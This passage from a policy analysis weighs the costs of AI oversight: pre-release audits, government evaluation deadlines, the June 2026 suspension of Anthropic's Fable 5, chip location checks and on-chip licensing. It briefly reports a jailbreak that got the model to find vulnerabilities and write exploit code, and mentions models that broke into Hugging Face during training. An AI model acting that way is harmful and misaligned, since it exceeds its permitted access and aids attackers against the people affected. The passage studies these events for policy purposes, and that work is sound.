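| For 25 days during training and five days afterwards | $2 million | $1.7 million | $3.7 million |
| Once a year, without holding up a release | $2 million | None | $2 million |

The loss is much smaller than a month of the company's total revenue, about $41 million, because customers keep paying for the old model. It could be larger than $10.3 million if a competitor released a similar model during the wait and customers signed long contracts with the competitor instead.

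The cost of a delay grows with revenue much faster than the cost of an audit does, so a leading developer could sincerely welcome an annual audit and still strongly oppose a mandatory waiting period.

Only some of the time before a release counts against the rule. If the developer would have spent five days testing the finished model anyway, a five-day review alongside those tests causes no delay. If the review finds that the model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, the weeks spent fixing it are not wasted, because the review is meant to lead to such fixes.

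### Reviewing a model while it is in training

Auditors can examine a company's security, staffing and release procedures long before a model is ready. They can also prepare their tests and try them on unfinished versions of the model. The last tests must wait for the finished version, because a model can gain new abilities late in training. Testing several versions would take more work, but even if that work doubled the $2 million in the example, the total would be $5.7 million instead of $12.3 million.

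Developers already do some testing before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. At $200 an hour, every thousand hours of this work would cost $200,000.

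The more important cost may have been staff. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This supports the companies' complaint about losing engineers to safety work, although no law required the move.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should have outside evaluators permanently embedded in them. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

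Embedding evaluators in companies could shorten the wait before release, because an evaluator who already knows a company's systems has less to learn when a model is nearly ready. Embedded evaluators could also examine models that are still in training or internal use, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. A review in the week before release would have come too late for those models.

Embedding has drawbacks, though. The evaluators would see some of the company's most valuable secrets, possibly for years, and might become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. The promises are also voluntary.

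### Deadlines for the government's tests

A developer that needs a government evaluation before release can lose months if the agency is short of staff. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law addresses this with a deadline. The most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

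CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI also wants clear thresholds for when a new model version needs another evaluation, so that small updates don't have to wait for one.

Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI has one team that takes 20 days to evaluate a model, and companies A, B and C submit models on the same day (these figures are also invented). The team finishes evaluating A's model on day 20, B's on day 40 and C's on day 60.

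| Rule | Company A releases | Company B releases | Company C releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Day 20, evaluated | Day 40, evaluated | Day 60, evaluated |
| 30-day deadline | Day 20, evaluated | Day 30, evaluation unfinished | Day 30, evaluation unfinished |
| 30-day deadline with a 15-day extension | Day 20, evaluated | Day 40, evaluated | Day 45, evaluation unfinished |

The extension in the last row is one of Khan's suggestions. She would also accept funding that kept pace with the number of models to evaluate. With three teams, CAISI would finish all three evaluations on day 20, and neither the deadline nor the extension would matter.

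More staff would also cost less than the delay they prevented. A team of ten people at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, about half of what the developer in the earlier example loses in a 30-day wait. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would give CAISI $100 million a year, although this would also have to cover its work on standards and the supervision of private auditors. Khan expects the main difficulties to be hiring experts at government salaries and setting up computers that can handle classified information.

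A deadline still makes sense, because without one, government delays hurt only the developer. But a developer that disliked outside scrutiny could submit its model when CAISI was overloaded. A short extension would make this less attractive while still giving the developer a date to plan around.

Khan also points out that publishing CAISI's findings, or suing a developer afterwards, would not undo a catastrophe. That objection applies even if CAISI always finishes on time, because OpenAI's plan would never let CAISI block a release. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge block one.

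### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

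Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and it took effect immediately. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Clears Major IPO Hurdle As US Lifts Export Controls* reported that the order was an export control requiring Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access to the two models. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Customers could still use its other models.

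The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so other researchers with access to the report could check the claim.

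On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision. The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

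Neither of Anthropic's announcements gives a figure for lost revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported in October that the company's IPO prospectus warned of losses from government actions, but that warning does not measure any loss in June. Eighteen days' worth of Anthropic's annual revenue would not be a reliable estimate either, because customers could switch to its older models and some may have postponed their work.

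Some of the other drawbacks are clearer. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. But the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The older model Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so the episode continued to affect Fable 5 users after the suspension ended.

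Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their research. It has not put a price on these commitments, and some of them extend work it was already doing.

The suspension of Fable 5 differs from the 30-day wait in the example because it interrupted a product that people were already using. Customers can plan around a later launch date, but they had no warning that the model would become unavailable on a Friday evening. The US government had helped test the safeguards before launch, so a review before release does not guarantee that a model can stay on the market.

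The order might have been less disruptive if Anthropic had been able to verify its customers' nationality, because it could then have kept Fable 5 running for Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), tells developers to consider whether they need such controls. But checking every user would be expensive and intrusive, and a developer would be paying mainly to prepare for an order that might never come.

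Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argues that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, companies would have to stop releasing new ones, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Ratings would depend on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it.

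A shared scale could prevent some unnecessary suspensions if the government agreed in advance which scores would justify a suspension. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to, so the government would need to test it against known jailbreaks before relying on it.

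## What does it cost to verify where chips are, and why did chipmakers object?

Checking the country where each exported AI chip is located would probably cost a few million dollars a year, because many chips already contain the necessary hardware. Chipmakers feared a larger cost, that foreign customers would take location checks for American spying and buy elsewhere. Nvidia resisted the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to require such checks on exported chips. In November 2026, the company told some foreign customers to install Nvidia's own location software.

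Location checks are meant to catch smugglers. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but a shell company in Malaysia or another third country can import them legally, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes this method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still getting through.

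### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur. A trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, or two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A ten-millisecond round trip by fibre therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres, instead of the 1,500 kilometres that a radio signal could cover:

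maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A chip that replies sooner can't be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but he can't make it look nearer, because the reply can't travel faster than light.

The result is a region, because the response time gives only the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around Singapore includes Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, since cables bend and every router on the way adds a little time. If these delays took up four of the ten milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 kilometres, but the landmark can measure only the total time.

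Even with landmarks in several cities, the method works badly near a border. Nanning, in southern China, is a little over 300 kilometres from Hanoi, so a landmark in Hanoi would need to receive a chip's reply within about three milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Nanning.

Satellite navigation would be far more precise, but its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Just knowing which country a chip is in would help a lot. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, had no idea which chips to investigate.

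### Why existing chips may need only software

Timing alone proves only that some machine replied, so a smuggler could leave a laptop in Kuala Lumpur to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

Remote attestation stops this. The chip's secret key is inside the processor, so the laptop can't produce the right signature. The laptop could forward the request to Shenzhen and pass the signed reply back, but the extra distance would measurably delay the reply. It can't replay an old reply either, because the landmark sends a different number each time.

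Grunewald says modern AI chips can already prove their identity in this way. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the necessary key. If so, only the firmware, the basic software that runs the chip, would need to be updated. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

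A major change to a chip's design takes two to three years, so some critics thought the original bill's 180-day deadline was unrealistic. But by one IAPS estimate, the software route could take as little as six months.

The method has weaknesses. Anyone who extracted the key from a chip could imitate that chip from anywhere. A chip that stops replying may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security, so somebody has to investigate.

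### What the checks would cost

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer, also citing IAPS, reports that full coverage would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates conflict unless the cheaper system uses far fewer new servers, perhaps by renting existing ones as the H100 demonstration did.

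Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is small. Spread over 100,000 chips, it comes to $125 per chip annually. At the rate the Financial Times found, smugglers would move about $4 billion of chips a year.

Neither estimate seems to include much for investigating chips that stop replying. As an invented example, if 1% of 100,000 chips stopped replying each month and each case took an hour of staff time at $200, the investigations would cost $2.4 million a year, about as much as 100 landmarks. Visiting a distant data centre would take far more than an hour.

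The alternatives to timed signals probably cost more. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that timed signals were the cheapest option in the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). An inspector has to travel to the site for each check, whereas sending another signal costs almost nothing once the system exists.

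The government's share would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees at $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that the bill's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which a federal law on mandates treats such costs as large.

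That second figure is a poor guide to Nvidia's costs. It covers only requests for information to companies that don't need an export licence. The Budget Office left out the cost of the location checks because the law on mandates excludes licence conditions.

Verifying chip locations might save some companies money. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports could reduce the burden of export controls, because chip owners could use them to show that they hadn't passed their chips on to a banned buyer. Companies would benefit in this way only if the Commerce Department accepted the reports in place of other paperwork, or issued licences faster to companies that supplied them.

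### How the Chip Security Act changed

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, first described his plans in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. He wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. With Foster's support, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced a bill in May 2025 that required only the tracking.

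As published, the Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms. By July 2025 lawmakers had drafted a softer version, and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows the changes from the original. Huizenga offered a later text in June 2026, available in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

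| Clause | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Chips "outfitted with" mechanisms that verify location | Chips "secured by" mechanisms that verify location | Chips "secured by" a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a study of methods and costs due after 210 days |
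| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security, with no examples | Adds site inspections, company certifications and timed signals as examples | Similar list, and the method can differ by region and company |
| Kill switches | No exclusion, and a study of ways to alter how smuggled chips work | The Act does not direct the department to require them | Same |
| Changes to hardware | No exclusion | The Act does not direct the department to require location hardware | The Act does not direct the department to require physical changes for location checks |
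| Stronger mechanisms later | Required if the department finds them appropriate | Same | Optional for the department |
| Waiver | None | Possible if foreign chips undermine the rule and wider export controls haven't solved the problem | Possible if the checks also unduly burden American competitiveness |

"Outfitted with" suggests a feature that comes with the chip, while "secured by" describes how the chip is kept, so a locked data centre where somebody regularly counts the chips can qualify. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could certify that it still has every chip there, provided it controls their operation, repair and disposal. The department could require timed signals for a buyer that was unknown a year earlier.

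This moved the bill from a design standard towards a performance standard. The June 2026 text goes further than the July draft, because it requires evidence of diversion where the draft required evidence of location. An exporter can now meet the rule without building anything into the chip, so long as its method would reveal smuggling. (The original wasn't a pure design standard, since it left the choice of technique fairly open.)

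The bill's performance standard is still incomplete because it doesn't set what share of diverted chips a mechanism must catch, or how quickly. The Commerce Department would have to define "reliable," and a company can't know its costs until the department does.

The flexible wording also allows some weaker methods. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes smugglers who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. An inspector counting boxes might have missed this, but a timed check would have caught it because a dummy server has no key to sign the reply.

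### Is a location check a backdoor?

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal security, and that all secret backdoors are dangerous vulnerabilities, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. The company's chief security officer, David Reber, compared a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* summarises his argument that security should depend on several layers of protection, external testing and the user's consent.

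Reber is right about kill switches. If the manufacturer can turn off a hospital's computers, so can a thief who steals the manufacturer's credentials. But a timed reply gives the landmark no control over the chip and no access to the customer's data. The check can also be public and done with the customer's knowledge and agreement.

Location verification by timed reply reveals roughly where a machine is. Critics have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal of the 1990s, but the comparison is poor because the Clipper Chip would have given officials a way to decrypt private telephone calls.

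A narrower version of the objection is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that location features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Any function that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe, and a mistake in the firmware would affect every chip that runs it. An owner who keeps a data centre off the internet would have to connect it, which might be a bigger risk than smuggling. Later versions of the bill address that last case by accepting inspections.

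Supporters have overstated how much the bill rules out. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The relevant clause says only that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, or meaningfully weaken its cybersecurity. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A future administration couldn't rely on the Act to require kill switches, but the Act wouldn't stop it from looking for authority elsewhere.

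The June 2026 text would also let the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. A timed signal reveals only the region a chip is in, but this record would link the chip to a named company. Like the government's list of large training runs, the record would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

Nvidia also had grounds to worry about stricter rules later. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose a law requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate. That is a good reason to oppose the later bill, but a weaker reason to oppose one that only requires checks on where chips are.

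### Would foreign buyers go elsewhere?

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The security specialist Bruce Schneier drew attention to the accusation in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia denied the accusation, and Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail. But within days a White House official, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that the government was discussing changes to chips that would make them easier to track.

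The episode supports part of Nvidia's case. The Chip Security Act hadn't passed, no H20 was known to contain a tracker, and Nvidia still had to defend itself to the government of a large market. However, China was already trying to replace foreign chips with its own, so it had a reason to raise doubts about Nvidia whatever Congress did. The summons is weaker evidence of how buyers in Malaysia, Brazil or the Netherlands would react, because their governments have no such dispute with Washington.

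These buyers also had few alternatives. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, was still far behind in quality and scale. A Malaysian data centre that gave up Nvidia chips to avoid a location check would have had to offer customers a slower service. The threat of losing sales will become more serious if Huawei catches up, and the bill's waiver is meant for that situation.

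Secret tracking would probably damage trust more than an open check would. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments* covered a claim that American officials had hidden trackers in some server shipments bound for China. A buyer who believes this already has reason to be suspicious. An announced check, with published code that the buyer's engineers can examine, might reassure that buyer a little.

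Share prices provide thin evidence that investors didn't expect tracking to badly hurt cloud companies. When Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement in November 2026, shares of two cloud companies it could affect, IREN of Australia and Nebius of the Netherlands, rose about 9% (Moran, 2026, *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*). But shares move for many reasons, and these companies' shareholders aren't the foreign governments whose trust Nvidia was worried about.

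### Was tracking chips infeasible?

Nvidia used to say it couldn't track its products after selling them. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade groups complained to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about "burdensome" tracking requirements and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any law was passed. The June 2026 text makes such a review the law's first step, not a condition for passing it.

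In March 2026 the SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote that the bill's requirements were new, untested and potentially infeasible. They were new, since no government had required chip exporters to verify chip locations on a large scale. "Untested" was partly fair. Engineers had shown that the method worked on H100s, but a demonstration with cooperative owners doesn't show whether it works when an owner tries to cheat.

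The claim that verifying location was infeasible was much weaker. By then Nvidia had its own software, Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify which country a chip was in, but didn't say whether it would work against smuggling.

Foster says Nvidia's representatives were more confident in private. According to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review, he said they told him in technical discussions that of course they could meet the bill's requirements, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia hadn't answered requests for comment when the story appeared in November 2026. Foster sponsors the bill, so his account calls for some caution, but it fits what the company did two weeks later.

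On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software will verify which chips these companies have and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

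The announcement shows that location software is feasible for customers who cooperate, but not that Fleet Intelligence can catch a determined smuggler, who has a strong incentive to remove it or feed it false data. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, a small share of those in use and probably not the ones smugglers were handling.

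### Why Nvidia changed course

Falling costs are an unlikely explanation for Nvidia's decision, because there is little sign that anything became cheaper between March and November 2026. The keys were already in the chips, the H100 demonstration dates from 2025 or earlier, and Fleet Intelligence had existed since December. Low technical cost let Nvidia announce a requirement quickly, but it doesn't explain why the company waited almost a year.

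Until the Justice Department brought smuggling charges in 2025, Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that chips were not being smuggled. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A former congressional staff member told Reuters that Nvidia was considered the bill's biggest opponent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*.

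Reports emerged in November of a relationship between Huang and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged chip smuggling. Some reports called her a suspected Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry said the espionage allegations were unfounded, and Megaspeed said it complied with export law. Huang resigned and returned 11 days later. Nvidia made its announcement the day before he was due to answer questions from three congressional committees.

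The timing strongly suggests that Nvidia acted when it did because of pressure. It may also have had less reason by then to worry about Chinese suspicion. Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

Nvidia may also have hoped to influence the final rules. If the Commerce Department accepts Fleet Intelligence as a chip security mechanism, Nvidia can comply with software it has already written, while a smaller chipmaker would have to build its own or rely on inspections.

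### The defence bill

Supporters attached the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate's version included it by early November, along with two other bills on chip exports. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

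On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed to enter the final package. Maggie Eastland reported this in Business Standard, citing people familiar with the negotiations, who also said the bills had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the President had to sign it. Inclusion wasn't certain until then, since Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to remove a different chip bill from the previous year's package.

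If the Act passes with the June timetable, the Commerce Department will have to issue final rules about a year later, probably in late 2027. Chipmakers won't know what their checks must achieve until then.

### Chips that stay put but serve Chinese customers

Location verification can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips never move. The Commerce Department addressed this in a separate rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

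Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure in the export rules based on a chip's peak speed and the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country.

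At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and over ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore applies to customers with much less computing power than frontier developers, though far more than anyone renting a few servers.

Most of the work is identifying customers. A supplier must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have owners in restricted countries, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. A data centre that already serves such customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

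As with the identity checks proposed in 2024, checking a customer this large should cost very little compared with its contract. But a Chinese group could rent 200 chips through each of five subsidiaries, so a careful data centre also has to check customers below the limit.

The larger costs are lost sales and delay. Nvidia warned in July that restrictions on remote access could have a material effect on its business. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import at once.

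The rule may not survive in its present form. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it had supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. The law firm WilmerHale makes both points in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia said on 30 November that it was implementing the rule and would support a law to authorise it. Companies can send comments to the department until 19 January 2027.

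## Why do requirements built into chips cost more?

A monitoring function built into a chip costs more than a reporting rule because the chipmaker has to design it years ahead, protect it from tampering by the chip's owner, and support it for as long as anyone uses the chip. The circuits are cheap. Nobody has published a total price, but if the function made chips even 1% slower, a large developer would lose far more than it would spend on filing reports.

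A hardware design standard would prescribe what every advanced AI chip must contain. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, sketches a design in which every high-performance data centre chip has a hardened security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware was up to date and, where the law required a licence, that the licence was current. If either check failed, the chip would not run.

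Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses similar functions to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But every buyer of an AI chip would pay for the module, including a university that needs only eight chips. By contrast, the Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting proposal to affect at most 15 companies.

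### Counting operations on the chip

AI chips already record some of their activity. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, which engineers use to find faults in their programs. The owner can reset these counters, so a regulator can't rely on them. A secure meter would have to be beyond the owner's control, keep its count when the power goes off, and sign each reading with the chip's secret key.

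Saving a count of a chip's operations is hard because an H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 of them a second, and flash memory, which holds data without power, is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of security, AI and policy researchers, suggests saving the count about once an hour. A capacitor would store enough energy to save it once more if the power failed.

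A simpler meter would count clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. But the clock also ticks while the chip waits for data. If a regulator assumed the chip worked at full speed in every cycle, and its real utilisation was 40%, the estimate would be 2.5 times the true figure, and a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would be counted as 10^26.

A compute threshold applies to a whole training run, but the meter measures only one chip. In a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s, each chip performs about 10^21 operations, and somebody has to add up 100,000 signed readings. If the developer hands over only 80,000 of them, the run appears to total 8 × 10^25, below a threshold of 10^26. The regulator therefore also needs reliable evidence of which chips worked together.

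### Proving what a company trained

A meter shows how much a chip computed but not what it computed. Proof of training would show that a model came from a particular training run. In a method that Ansari credits to Jia and colleagues, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data it used between snapshots. A verifier can start from one snapshot, repeat the training on the recorded data and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

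Yonadav Shavit's version also uses the chip, whose firmware would regularly compute a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer couldn't invent a different training history later, because the false snapshots wouldn't match the hashes.

The verifier can check a log by repeating only part of the run. Suppose the log has 10,000 segments and 500 of them are false. If the verifier repeats 100 segments chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. But if only one segment were false, the verifier would miss it 99% of the time.

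Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^24 operations. In early 2025, that would have cost about $1 million and taken 1,000 H100s 29 days at 40% utilisation.

It would also expose the model and its data to whoever owns those chips, so Shavit suggests using a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else, would prevent this exposure, but it takes too much computation for a large training run. Ansari adds that existing methods aren't yet provably secure, and that none works at the scale of frontier training at a reasonable cost.

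Proof of training also can't show by itself that a developer didn't train a second model in secret. A secure meter would help by counting the operations the chips perform. If the chips performed 10^26 operations and the logged run accounts for 8 × 10^25, the developer has to explain the other 2 × 10^25.

### Licences that expire

A chip licence is a digital key that lets a chip do a certain amount of work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Each block would control something the chip can't work without.

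A block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the block generates a different number each time.

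The licence has to expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown building with no internet connection.

When a less drastic licence expired, it would only slow the chip down. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, so licensing has a commercial precedent. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulated Nvidia's A100 and found that restricting its on-chip memory could make it up to 80% slower. The circuits for slowing it were small, with fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit.

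### Where the costs arise

The extra circuit area adds little to the cost. Petrie estimates that a security block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once the designer adds protection against tampering. Even at four times the size, the blocks would take up only 2% of the chip.

A loss of performance could cost much more. Some designs would pass all data entering or leaving the chip through a separate guarantee processor, which checks that the chip is following the rules. Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip. If it slowed the chip by 1% (an invented figure), OpenAI would lose about $500 million of the $50 billion it has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Reporting its training runs would have cost it about $67,000 a year.

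Design and validation take 18 months to four years, according to a CNAS estimate that Ansari cites. CNAS expects most of the difficulty to be in making the security strong enough, but it doesn't estimate a price. To illustrate with invented numbers, 100 engineers at $500,000 a year would cost $75 million over 18 months, and 200 engineers would cost $400 million over four years. Spread over a million chips, that is $75 to $400 per chip.

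Chipmakers can afford that, but they would worry more about delaying a new product. *Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon*, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, warns that it is nearly impossible to add security to a chip after designing it. If a function isn't ready in time, the chipmaker must either delay the new chip or leave the function out until the next generation, about two years later.

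Tamper resistance is probably the hardest part to engineer. The security functions on today's AI chips protect a cloud customer from other customers and from the cloud provider. A monitoring mechanism also has to resist tampering by the chip's owner, who can open the machine and work on it for as long as they like. Engineers have long protected smart cards from tampering, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. A sealed enclosure has to let that heat out, and it may also keep technicians from repairing the chip.

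False alarms add to the cost. Suppose each chip's enclosure wrongly detects tampering once every ten years on average. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day. If each false alarm permanently disables the chip, the owner loses a tenth of the cluster every year. If the enclosure only records the alarm, the owner loses much less, but someone still has to investigate.

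A weaker standard would therefore save a lot of money. A tamper-evident chip doesn't stop an attack but shows signs of it afterwards, and CNAS thinks this could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari would also accept imperfect protection, as long as evasion costs a company more than compliance and an attack by a government leaves evidence. Neither gives a price for these levels of security.

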